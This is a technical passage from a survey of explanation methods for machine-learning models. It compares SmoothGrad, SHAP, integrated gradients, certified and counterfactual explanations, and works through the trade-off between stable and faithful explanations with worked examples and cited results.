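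They tested both methods on small two-layer networks trained on simulated data, on company bankruptcies and on online shopping sessions. For each test input they drew ten random neighbours, took the largest change in the explanation, and averaged it over the test set. This average approached zero on all three data sets as the number of noisy copies grew. SmoothGrad levelled off after about 200 copies, sooner and closer to zero than C-LIME. But the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and so did every feature of the bankruptcy and shopping data. The noisy copies of one company were therefore spread about as widely as the companies themselves. An average over such a wide region would be stable for almost any model, and it gives little information about the one company.

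### A smoothed explanation describes a smoother model

Averaging gradients over noise gives the gradient of an averaged model. Define

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

which is the output you get by running the model on many noisy copies and averaging the scores. The noise doesn't depend on $x$, so you can differentiate inside the average:

$$\nabla F(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

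The right-hand side is SmoothGrad. The identity also holds for a finite number of copies, provided the same noise vectors appear on both sides. Yeh and colleagues mention the connection in their appendix. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) derives it from mollification, which smooths a function by averaging it against a kernel, and uses the theory to design five other kernels for the noise.

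A SmoothGrad heatmap is therefore an exact gradient explanation of $F$, while the deployed model is usually $f$. How much this matters depends on how much $F$ and $f$ differ. For the wavy model with σ = 0.03, $F(x)$ is $x+0.0001\sin(100x)$. Because this never differs from $f$ by more than 0.01, few people would object to an explanation of $F$.

The result is different for a model with a narrow spike. Let $f(x)=\max(0,\,1-100|x|)-0.5$, with the prediction "yes" when the score is positive. At $x=0.004$ the score is 0.1, so the model predicts "yes", and the slope is −100. With σ = 0.1, nearly all the noisy copies miss the spike, so the averaged score is −0.46 and its slope is about −0.02. SmoothGrad therefore gives a very stable explanation, but of a "no" that the model did not predict.

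Deploying $F$ closes this gap, because the system then predicts from the averaged scores and the SmoothGrad heatmap is exact for the function that makes the decision. Each prediction takes $n$ runs of the network instead of one, and the network has to classify noisy inputs, which it may do less accurately. Yeh and colleagues note that averaging over noise also makes the predictions more robust. But a system that deploys $F$ has stable explanations because its model is smooth, as the inheritance view implies. The two sides then differ only over whether to call $f$ or $F$ the model.

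The explanation has to average the same output that the system averages. Some smoothed classifiers count votes from the noisy copies of the input, where each vote is only the predicted label. A tiny change to the input doesn't change the label, except exactly at a boundary, so the label's gradient is zero almost everywhere and the average of the gradients is zero too. The covariance formula still works when applied to the votes, and it gives the exact gradient of a class's share of them.

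*NoiseGrad* (2021) adds noise to the model's weights instead of the input and averages the explanations of the resulting networks. FusionGrad, from the same paper, adds noise to both. By the same argument, NoiseGrad applied to gradients explains the average output of many slightly different networks. The bounds for SmoothGrad don't cover NoiseGrad, because they depend on how much the noisy copies of two neighbouring inputs overlap.

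### Whether stability costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian prove that a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness exists for SmoothGrad, and they say that the argument holds for any model.

The wavy model shows such a trade-off in its simplest form. If faithfulness concerns only tiny changes to one feature, the input gradient is exactly right, and any smoothing that changes it makes it less faithful. With σ = 0.01, the smoothed derivative differs from 1 by up to 0.61 and from the true derivative by up to 0.39. With σ = 0.03, these maximum differences are 0.01 and 0.99. They always add up to 1, so any gain in stability reduces accuracy by the same amount. On a linear model, the gradient is already stable and SmoothGrad equals it at every noise width, so smoothing doesn't reduce accuracy.

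For a general model, how far SmoothGrad can move from the true gradient depends on the model's curvature. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, SmoothGrad stays within $\beta\sigma\sqrt d$ of the true gradient on average, because a noise vector with $d$ entries has an average length of at most $\sigma\sqrt d$. Smoothing therefore distorts the gradient little when the model has low curvature, but it is also least needed there because the gradient already changes slowly.

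Tan and Tian's claim to be the first to introduce the trade-off is doubtful. In 2021, *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had already approximated the model by a quadratic function around the input and concluded that making saliency maps more robust reduces accuracy. Yeh and colleagues raised the same worry in 2019 and also offered an answer to it.

They answer that a user may care about larger changes than the gradient describes. They built a continuous function of two features $a$ and $b$ whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At the point (20, 11.9), the function equals 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), which implies that $b$ is irrelevant. Yet raising $b$ by 4 increases the function to 18. The average gradient over a very wide neighbourhood is close to (½, ½), which correctly predicts this increase of 2. This average is also nearly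 the same at every input, so for a change of this size, smoothing makes the explanation both more stable and more faithful.

Yeh and colleagues also prove when this happens for explanations in general. Their infidelity measure compares the effect that an explanation predicts for a change $I$ with the actual effect. The infidelity of the smoothed explanation is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

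times the average infidelity of the original explanation over the neighbourhood. $C_1$ is small when the model responds to $I$ in much the same way at all the neighbouring inputs. $C_2$ is never larger than 1, and it is small when the explanation overestimates the effect at some neighbours and underestimates it at others, so that the errors cancel. They state the theorem for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt2$, but the denominator is positive only for $C_1$ below ¼. If $C_1$ is 0.04, for example, the theorem guarantees an improvement when $C_2$ is below 0.6. In the striped function the errors cancel almost completely.

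As they increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, the explanation became steadily more stable, while its infidelity first fell and then gradually rose. Moderate smoothing therefore improved both properties, while further smoothing improved stability but reduced fidelity. In their main experiments they used a radius of 0.2 and averaged the results over 50 images from each data set. They tested both plain explanations and explanations multiplied by the input. Lower is better in both columns, and the infidelity scores are comparable only within a row.

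| Explanation and data | Max-sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
| Integrated gradients, MNIST | 0.77, 0.22 | 2.75, 1.52 |
| Gradient times input, CIFAR-10 | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| Gradient times input, ImageNet | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |

On ImageNet, smoothing halved the sensitivity and left the infidelity almost unchanged. This is good evidence that explanations can be made more stable without becoming much less faithful, but it does little to show that smoothing makes explanations of large photographs more faithful. Yeh and colleagues estimated max-sensitivity from 50 random neighbours of each image, so a deliberate search could have found larger changes in the explanations.

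On ImageNet, however, the same experiments found that an explanation that minimises infidelity for the removal of square patches was both the most faithful and the least stable of the methods compared. It had by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, and the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33.

A small user study suggests that the gains from smoothing may not help users. Yeh and colleagues trained two networks to classify pictures of birds and frogs, one using the image and the other using the caption printed next to it. Sixteen people looked at heatmaps and judged whether each network relied on the image or the caption. Smoothing reduced the infidelity of the gradient explanation from 0.55 to 0.38, but the share of correct answers rose only from 47 to 50 percent, a difference of one answer out of the 32 given for each method. Guessing would also achieve 50 percent. With the explanation that had the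 lowest possible infidelity, 88 percent of answers were correct.

Whether smoothing reduces faithfulness also depends on how the faithfulness measure treats noise. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) presents MeTFA, which samples explanations under noise and uses a statistical test to decide which features matter. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanation methods on the usual measures and raised it considerably on new measures that reward robust features. The paper suggests that explanations without MeTFA score well on the usual measures because they overfit to fragile features. Even if so, a faithful explanation should show those features if the deployed model relies on them. Subhash and colleagues also accept that lowering sensitivity can reduce faithfulness, but not that it always must.

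### Measuring the trade-off and choosing a point on it

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that the grain in a gradient heatmap is a true record of what the network does rather than noise, because ReLU networks make sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. On this account, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM produce cleaner heatmaps because they explain a smoother surrogate for the network.

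To measure how much gets lost, they split a heatmap into spatial frequencies, as an audio engineer splits a sound into low and high notes. Fine grain corresponds to high frequencies. If $S(\omega)$ is the strength of frequency ω in the heatmap, the expected frequency is

$$\mathrm{EF}=\int\omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

The "explanation gap" is the difference between the expected frequency for the original network and for its smooth surrogate. A large gap indicates that smoothing has removed a lot of detail from the network's own gradient. The proposed remedy is to train the network with a smoother activation function, so that its gradient needs less smoothing.

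A small gap is much weaker evidence, because the strength of each frequency doesn't depend on where in the image a pattern lies. If a heatmap moved as a whole from the trailer truck to the cloud, its expected frequency would hardly change, so the gap would be close to zero even though the explanation was wrong.

Expected frequency also does not measure explanation stability. A linear model with random weights, for example, has a very grainy heatmap, but that heatmap is exactly the same for every input. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) distinguishes the two properties, defining robustness as how little the explanation varies between inputs and smoothness as how little it varies between the features of one input.

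The same paper proposes that users set the trade-off themselves, by giving a weight to each of faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and complexity, rather than accept the balance that comes with a particular explanation method. An optimiser then finds the explanations with the best weighted total. It has to find them together, because the robustness of one explanation depends on the explanations of other inputs.

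Suppose a model's gradients at two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The explanation method minimises the squared distance of each explanation from its gradient, plus λ times the squared distance between the two explanations. The resulting explanations lie on the line between the gradients, and the distance between them is $1/(1+2\lambda)$ of the distance between the gradients. With λ = 1 they are (⅔, ⅓) and (⅓, ⅔). A larger λ brings both closer to (½, ½). The model does not determine λ, so somebody has to decide how much inaccuracy to accept for a given amount of stability in the task.

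### Certified explanations

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input up to a given size can alter the explanation in a specified way. It covers every attack within that limit, including those that no search has found.

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) certify how many of the k most important pixels must remain in the top k. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues note that this requires several key modifications to SmoothGrad. The main one is to sparsify the gradient of each noisy copy of the input before averaging, setting the unimportant entries to zero and keeping the others between 0 and 1.

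Values between 0 and 1 help because averaging them over normally distributed noise limits how fast the average can change. If a pixel's average is $q$, then moving the input by a distance δ keeps the average between $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q)-\delta/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\delta/\sigma)$. A pixel with an average of 0.9 therefore keeps a higher average than one that starts at 0.1 for every δ below 1.28σ. For averages of 0.6 and 0.4, the limit is only 0.25σ. The model doesn't change, because only the explanation is smoothed.

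Pixel-level certification applies the same principle to any attribution method. It turns the heatmap of each noisy copy into a black-and-white map of important and unimportant pixels, then takes a majority vote across the copies for each pixel. If at least 75 percent of all possible noisy copies agree on a pixel, its status can't change within a distance of 0.67σ. The program estimates this share from a sample and abstains on pixels without a clear majority. Here too the model stays unaltered, and the certificate applies to the voted map rather than to the original heatmap.

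These distances are much smaller than the changes allowed in the attacks that started the debate. Ghorbani and colleagues let every pixel value change by 8 on a scale of 255. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing them all by that much gives a total distance of about 12 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Even if 99.9 percent of the noisy copies agreed on a pixel, σ would have to be almost 4 to cover that distance, and that much noise would make the photograph unrecognisable. The general bound for SmoothGrad has the same limitation. Two averages of gradients no longer than $G$ cannot differ by more than $2G$, so the bound adds nothing once the inputs are more than 2.5σ apart. SmoothGrad may still resist such an attack in practice, but none of these proofs guarantees it.

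*Improving Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023) also changes the model. A vision transformer computes attention weights for the patches of an image, and many people read these weights as an explanation. The paper requires that when the input changes slightly, the k patches with the largest attention weights stay mostly the same and the distribution of predictions stays stable. Its method, Denoised Diffusion Smoothing, combines randomised smoothing with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images. Both the explanation and the prediction come from the smoothed transformer.

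Multiplicative smoothing certifies a different property, for explanations that consist of a set of selected features. The classifier sees only those features, with the rest masked, and the explanation counts as stable if revealing a few more doesn't change the predicted label. An ordinary network doesn't guarantee this, so the method replaces it with a smoothed one. For each prediction, the smoothed network masks the input at random many times, keeping each feature with probability λ, and averages the outputs.

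The guarantee comes from limiting how often extra features can affect the network's input. If someone reveals $m$ extra features, the input changes only when the random mask keeps at least one of them, which happens with probability at most $m\lambda$. Each class probability therefore changes by at most $m\lambda$. If the winning class leads by a margin of 0.6 and $\lambda$ is ⅛, the label is guaranteed not to change when up to two features are added. A smaller $\lambda$ allows more, but the network then receives less of each image, which tends to reduce its accuracy. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a user who wants it has to deploy that classifier.

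A statistical version of this guarantee leaves the model unchanged. It draws sets of extra features at random and estimates the share that don't change the label, rather than proving that no set can change it. By a standard inequality for sample averages, 150 draws are enough to estimate this share to within 0.1 with 90 percent confidence, however steep the network is. But an estimated share of 95 percent doesn't help the user recognise the remaining sets, which an attacker would look for.

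## The view that explanations of an unstable model should change

A heatmap may change from one input to another because the model reached the same prediction in a different way. In that case, an explanation that stays the same is wrong for at least one of the two inputs. Methods that smooth either the model or the explanation still treat a changing heatmap as a fault.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that researchers who test explanations for stability overlook the possibility that the model's reasoning has changed. The tests usually require the original and altered inputs to get the same label, but this is weak evidence that the model reasoned the same way about both. There are only a few classes, so different calculations can produce the same label. With two classes, a model that assigned labels at random would give both inputs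 the same label half of the time.

This argument establishes only that a change in an explanation may come from the model. A change in an exact input gradient always does, but a change in a LIME explanation may come from LIME's random sampling.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network on points arranged in circles and made slightly altered copies of test points. All the copies kept their labels, but some produced internal activations that resembled those of the other class. They conclude that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does, so they divide the change in the explanation by the change in activations or outputs.

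That ratio penalises an explanation for changing more than the model, but never for changing less. SmoothGrad was the most stable method by these measures on data about credit, bail and income, but this is not evidence that its explanations changed when the model's behaviour did.

### How a stable heatmap can hide a fault

Suppose a model scores microscope slides by how abnormal the tissue looks, $t$, but also reacts to the brightness $m$ of a tag that the scanner prints in the corner:

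$$f(t,m)=t+\max(0,\,1-200\,|m-0.505|)$$

The tag matters only when its brightness is between 0.500 and 0.510. The model predicts "malignant" when the score is above 0.5. Two slides with $t=0.7$ and tag brightnesses of 0.498 and 0.503 score 0.7 and 1.3, so the model predicts "malignant" for both. The input gradient is (1, 0) for the first slide and (1, 200) for the second.

With σ = 0.1 and enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives the tag less than 0.02 on both slides. Nearly all the copies miss the narrow range where the tag matters, and the rising and falling slopes cancel among the rest. A hospital that sees only this stable heatmap would conclude that the model relies on tissue. It would not learn that a healthy slide with $t=0.1$ and a tag brightness of 0.503 scores 0.7 and is also labeled "malignant". The unstable gradient would have given the hospital a reason to check.

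Auditors sometimes want to see the explanation change. Subhash and colleagues describe a test that alters only a protected attribute, such as a person's recorded gender. If the explanation is faithful and responds only when the model does, a change in it shows that the model uses the attribute.

However, some correct changes are not worth reporting. The input gradient of the wavy model $x+0.01\sin(100x)$ is correct at every point, but few users would want a heatmap that tracked such a small ripple.

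A theorem in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument. It defines an explanation $E$ as locally faithful at $x$ if there is a constant $c>0$ such that, for every $x'$ near $x$,

$$d(E(x),E(x'))\ge c\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|$$

where $d$ is a distance between explanations. If the model's output jumps at $x$, there are inputs arbitrarily close to $x$ whose outputs stay a fixed amount away. Their explanations must stay a fixed amount away too, so no locally faithful explanation is stable at $x$.

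The theorem applies only when the model's score has a jump discontinuity, so it covers decision trees but not standard neural networks. For a network whose score is merely steep, the condition only sets a minimum on how much the explanation must change. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the condition with $c=1/\sqrt d$, by the completeness argument. The input gradient of a linear model violates it because the gradient stays constant while the score changes, even though the gradient describes the model perfectly.

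### Explaining the model or explaining the world

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, traces much of the disagreement to researchers' choice of what an explanation should show, which they rarely state. An explanation may describe how the model behaves near one input, how it turns inputs into outputs in general, or what change to the input would lead to another outcome. It may also show how the model captures a real pattern in the data. Hancox-Li argues that stability is desirable to the extent that we care about real patterns.

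Ju and colleagues trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, then blanked out the questions. The model still chose the same answer 64 percent of the time. In those cases, a heatmap that gave the question little importance could describe the model accurately, even though doing a reading test properly requires reading the question.

The link between stability and real patterns comes from the philosophy of science, where writers often credit it to the biologist Richard Levins. Hancox-Li gives several reasons for it. Every measurement has limited precision, so a finding that holds despite small changes to the input also holds despite small measurement errors. Outside chaotic systems, we expect similar events to have similar explanations. If several partly independent methods agree on a result, the result can be wrong only if all of them are wrong. Two fully independent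 methods that each fail 20 percent of the time both fail only 4 percent of the time.

These reasons are much weaker when someone has built the stability in. Smoothing makes the explanations of neighbouring inputs agree whatever the data, so their agreement is not evidence of a real pattern. A smooth model's accuracy on new data is better evidence, because those data could have contradicted its predictions.

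Hancox-Li also expects a model to process neighbouring inputs in similar ways, especially if they lead to the same output. Hancox-Li therefore takes the instability of LIME and SHAP as a reason to doubt that they capture how the model works. Ju and colleagues reject the expectation that neighbouring inputs are processed similarly. The slide model shows that this expectation can fail, but not how often it fails in trained networks.

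Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were willing to accept unstable explanations when the goal is debugging. Hancox-Li agrees only if debugging means checking that the model's outputs fit its mathematics. An engineer who wants to improve the model has to decide which features to build and which data to collect, and knowing which patterns exist outside the current model helps with those decisions.

People who have been refused credit are a harder case. Hancox-Li points out that they will probably read the explanation as a justification and expect it to rest on something real. This creates a moral hazard when many models predict equally well for different reasons, because an organisation can pick the one whose explanation looks best. Dong and Rudin, whom Hancox-Li cites, found that among models of reoffending with nearly equal accuracy, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history.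 An organisation could deploy a model in which race appears unimportant, and the model's explanations could still be faithful and stable.

### Judging the method apart from the model

If a change in the explanation can come from the model, a fair test of the explanation method has to exclude the part of the change that the model causes. Kiourti and colleagues attempt this in *Rethinking Robustness*. They argue that in earlier tests, two inputs count as similar if they look similar to a person, even though the model may treat them very differently.

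They therefore add a condition on the score. Let $F_y(x)$ be the logit of the predicted class $y$, which is the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. An input $\tilde x$ counts as similar to $x$ if

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho$$

Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the attribution of $x$ and the attributions of inputs similar to $x$. A lower OSR is better.

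Random noise was a poor source of similar inputs. Adding noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to every pixel made the network misclassify about half of the images. At 0.06, it misclassified 85 percent. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.04, only about 25 of 1,000 images kept the correct label. Tests that require the same label already discard the misclassified images, but which images remain depends on the model's resistance to noise.

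Kiourti and colleagues instead generate similar inputs with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator that makes images from random numbers and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. They train a new GAN for each image, using about 1,500 copies of that image as the "real" data, so the generator learns to produce near-copies. They also add two terms to the generator's training loss that are meant to preserve the label and control the score.

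The procedure enforces the definition only loosely. The training does not directly limit the distance from the original, and some generated images look like the original without being numerically close to it. The limit on the change in score is also very wide, at $\delta=5$ in the examples shown. With two classes, a fall of 5 in the winning logit can lower a probability of 99.9 percent to 87 percent. Kiourti and colleagues chose a large δ to include everything up to the point of misclassification, so the condition on the score adds little to the usual condition on the label. The printed training formula also penalises the generator until the score has fallen by at least δ, whereas the definition allows a change of at most δ. Since they report images within the limit, the formula may contain a mistake.

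The main experiment used two networks for each of three data sets, one trained fully and the other for only one or two passes through the data.

| Data | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | about 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

An older sensitivity measure, which compares an image with nearby training images of the same class, ranked the explanation methods differently on the good and bad networks. Integrated gradients came last on the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the bad one. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient heatmap, was third on the good X-ray network and last on the bad one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks for every data set. Kiourti and colleagues take this as a sign that OSR measures the method rather than the model.

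The constant order may have a simpler cause. OSR uses absolute distances, so methods that produce large values would rank low on any network. Agarwal and colleagues instead use percentage changes because attribution methods differ so much in scale.

The methods that did best on OSR were not the most faithful. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, measured by how well the attributions predict the fall in the score when random sets of pixels are removed. Integrated gradients and input times gradient were less stable and more faithful. Part of the gap may come from the fidelity measure. The latter two methods multiply gradients by the input or its distance from a baseline, so they are suited to predicting the effect of removing pixels, while SmoothGrad estimates the effect of small changes.

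### Equal scores do not mean equal reasons

Even a perfect version of the test, with $\delta=0$, would not remove the model's influence. For example, the model $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ has a score of 0.80 at both (0.80, 0.79) and (0.79, 0.80). Its input gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second, because the score equals the larger feature. The test would penalize the gradient explanation for this change, although the explanation is correct at both points.

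Which method is more stable can also depend on the model. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give (0.80, 0) and (0, 0.80) at these two points, a distance of 1.13, while the gradients are 1.41 apart, so integrated gradients are more stable on this model. For the model $x_1+x_2$, the two scores are again equal, but the gradient is more stable because it is (1, 1) at both points, while the integrated gradients are 0.014 apart.

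If an attribution method satisfies completeness, inputs with equal scores have the same total attribution, but it can be divided differently among the features. Gradients can also differ between inputs with equal scores. Wherever a model is smooth, its gradient is perpendicular to the surface formed by all inputs with the same score. If that surface curves, the gradient changes direction as the input moves along it, even though the score stays constant. Subhash and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and colleagues in which these surfaces appear to be highly curved in neural networks, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to toy functions.

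### When advice has to change

A refused applicant may only want to know what to change to reverse the decision. Computer scientists call this option recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2023), prove that no attribution method can both provide recourse and be continuous for every model. Continuity is a weak form of stability that requires only that the explanation makes no jumps. Every explanation with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous, so the theorem also rules out combining recourse with this stronger property for every model.

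Their definition of recourse has three parts.

1. A person at $x$ can move a distance of at most δ, possibly under further limits, such as being unable to change their age.
2. A utility function $u(x,y)$ states how much the person gains by moving from $x$ to $y$, and the person is satisfied if the gain is at least τ. Let $T(x)$ be the set of all points within reach that satisfy them.
3. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards some member of $T(x)$ whenever there is one:

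$$\phi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0\text{ and }y\in T(x)$$

The definition is lenient because the length of the attribution doesn't matter, any successful direction is enough, and the attribution can be anything if $T(x)$ is empty.

Let the model be $f(x)=x^2$ for a single feature. A person wants to raise the score by at least 1 and can change $x$ by at most 2. Moving right works from every point at or above −0.75, since $(x+2)^2-x^2=4x+4$. Moving left works from every point at or below 0.75. An attribution whose sign gives a direction that works must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though the person can succeed.

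SmoothGrad gives $2x$ for this model at every noise width. This explanation is continuous and fails only at $x=0$, where it is zero and so favors neither direction, although both would work. Even one such point can matter, because if the program rescales every attribution to length 1, the attribution jumps from −1 to 1 as $x$ passes zero. Integrated gradients do worse than the theorem requires. Fokkema and colleagues show that for $f(x)=e^{-x^2}$, with a baseline of zero and a person who wants to lower the score, integrated gradients point the wrong way for everyone above δ.

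They also built an example from van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. A program accepts a portrait if the average brightness of the person and the background differs by at least about 77 levels. If the person is slightly brighter than the background, the gradient points toward making the person brighter and the background darker, and if the person is slightly darker, it points the opposite way. When the two are equally bright, the gradient is zero everywhere. On one rejected picture, the gradient methods, SHAP and two versions of LIME all produced flat maps, and following them would not have changed the contrast.

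The model in the general proof is flat in the middle, rises on both sides and then levels off. In the middle, the label, the score and the gradient are identical at all neighbouring inputs, yet the advice has to switch from moving left to moving right. Smoothing the model around the person's current position can't help, because the advice depends on what the model does up to a distance δ away. The conflict arises whenever the region where moving left succeeds partly overlaps the region where moving right succeeds. Fokkema and colleagues therefore expect it in most non-trivial models, including neural networks, decision trees and linear models with one squared feature.

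Counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input with the desired outcome, always provide recourse when it exists, so they must sometimes change abruptly between similar inputs. Suppose a model rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The shortest move to the boundary is 0.99 to the right for a person at (0.01, 0) and 0.99 to the left for a person at (−0.01, 0). The two people are only 0.02 apart, but the changes they need differ by 1.98.

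If the model accepts the people inside the circle and rejects those outside, the problem disappears. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest-point explanation is continuous whenever the accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted points stays inside it. The explanation then never moves further than the input. Every linear classifier, however steep, has a convex accepted region, so for this kind of explanation the shape of the region matters more than the smoothness of the model.

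Few realistic models have a convex accepted region, and Fokkema and colleagues discuss alternatives. One is to ignore the points where the advice jumps, since they take up no volume in the simplest setting. However, everyone close to such a point could find someone almost identical to them who gets very different advice. Another option is to explain in terms of more abstract features. For example, "Increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected portrait, although the person must still choose how to do it.

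The explanation could also list several options. In the $x^2$ example, people between −0.75 and 0.75 would learn that they can move either way. The list still changes abruptly at 0.75, where the leftward option goes out of reach, but any two close neighbours share at least one option. Where recourse and stability conflict, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first and would keep as much stability as that allows.

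## Whether labels, scores or gradients must be stable

The views differ first on which property of the model an explanation's stability depends on. The stability proofs for SHAP and occlusion require only that the model's scores change slowly, at both real and masked inputs. A gradient explanation can be unstable even then, because its stability depends on the model's curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes with the input.

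### Why gradient explanations depend on curvature

The Hessian $H(x)$ is the matrix of all second derivatives of the score at $x$. Its norm $\|H(x)\|$ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Walk in a straight line from $x$ to $y$ and add up the changes in the gradient along the way:

$$\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(x)=\int_0^1 H(x+t(y-x))\,(y-x)\,dt$$

Each part of the walk contributes at most the largest Hessian norm on the line times the distance covered, so

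$$\|\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(x)\|_2\le\max_{0\le t\le 1}\|H(x+t(y-x))\|\cdot\|y-x\|_2$$

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this bound for curved paths, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). It is never smaller than the norm used here and can be up to $\sqrt d$ times as large, so the bound above is tighter.

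On any ball of inputs, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient explanation equals the largest Hessian norm in the ball. It can't be smaller, because over a very short step in the right direction, the gradient changes by almost exactly the Hessian norm times the length of the step. If "robust" means low curvature, a robust model is both necessary and sufficient for a gradient explanation with a small Lipschitz constant.

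A user who reads only the ranking of the features can tolerate some change in the gradients. If the Hessian norm never exceeds $\beta$, two features keep their order between inputs $x$ and $y$ whenever their gradients at $x$ differ by more than $\sqrt2\,\beta\|y-x\|_2$. Training can therefore protect the ranking by lowering the curvature or widening the gaps between the features' gradients. R2ET, the method in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), does both, and a simpler variant only widens the gaps.

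Integrated gradients depend on slope as well as curvature. If the gradient is never longer than $L$ and no feature is further than $R$ from its baseline value, then

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2\le\left(L+\tfrac12\beta R\right)\|x-y\|_2$$

The $L$ appears because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the distance from the baseline, which changes with the input. The factor of ½ appears because points near the baseline hardly move when the input does.

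### A robust label with an unstable gradient

Take a variant of the wavy model with a finer ripple,

$$f(x)=0.5x+0.001\sin(1000x)$$

which again predicts "yes" when the score is positive. Its Lipschitz constant is 1.5. At $x=1$ the score is about 0.5, so the label cannot change within a distance of 0.33. In fact the score is positive for every positive $x$, so the nearest change of label is a full unit away.

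The slope is $0.5+\cos(1000x)$, which swings from 1.5 to −0.5 over a distance of 0.0031. The gradient explanation therefore changes sign, so raising the feature appears to increase the prediction at one point and decrease it at a point nearby. The occlusion attribution, $f(x)-f(0)$, changes by less than 0.005 over the same distance. With one feature, exact SHAP and integrated gradients give the same number as occlusion, so they are just as stable.

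A ripple of the form $a\sin(kx)$ changes the score by at most $a$, the gradient by at most $ak$ and the curvature by at most $ak^2$. Here these limits are 0.001, 1 and 1,000. If $a$ shrinks and $k$ grows by the same factor, the gradient still changes by up to the same amount, while the change in the score shrinks towards zero. So a limit on how much the score changes, however strict, cannot rule out a large change in the gradient.

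Real networks show a milder version of this gap. Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2.5 percent of the input range. The network's accuracy fell only slightly, but the correlation between the gradient heatmaps of the original and noisy images fell a lot.

SmoothGrad removes nearly all of the ripple. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 multiplies the cosine by $e^{-4.5}$, or 0.011, so the averaged slope stays between 0.489 and 0.511.

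Which slope describes the function better depends on how large a change in $x$ the user is considering. If $x$ rises by 0.1 from a point where the exact slope is 1.5, the exact slope predicts a rise of 0.15 in the score and a slope of 0.5 predicts 0.05. The actual rise is 0.0495. By mean squared error over all starting points, the exact slope predicts better for changes below about 0.0019, and 0.5 predicts better for all larger ones.

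If the feature is a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, stored in the usual 256 levels, the smallest possible change is 0.0039. The exact slope would then be the better guide only for changes too small for a stored image to record, so an explanation of the image should use 0.5. An engineer studying the network itself may still want the exact slope, since Mehrpanah and colleagues are right that such sharp variation is a property of the network and not noise.

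### A fragile label with a constant gradient

Now take a linear classifier for colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 weights that are each 0.01 or −0.01. Move every input by 8/255, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each input contributes only 0.0003, but all the contributions have the same sign, so the score falls by

$$3072\times0.01\times\frac{8}{255}\approx0.96$$

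Any photograph with a score between 0 and 0.96 changes its label. If the directions were random, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically move by only 0.017.

The gradient is the same for every photograph because the Hessian is zero. Each SHAP value moves by 0.0003, too little to see in a heatmap.

For gradient explanations, then, a robust label is neither sufficient nor necessary.

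Scores that change slowly from one real input to the next are not sufficient either. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that if real data lie on a surface within the space of all possible inputs, one can fix a function's values on the surface and still freely choose its derivatives at right angles to it. Suppose that $x_2=0$ in all real data, and let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2\sin(1000x_1)$. On real data the score is $x_1$, but the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $\sin(1000x_1)$, which can go from −1 to 1 when $x_1$ changes by about 0.0031.

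### Changing the heatmap while the scores stay the same

The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues pushed a heatmap as far as possible from the original. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose what the new heatmap looks like. For an image $x$ and a target heatmap $h^t$, they searched for an altered image $\tilde x$ that minimises

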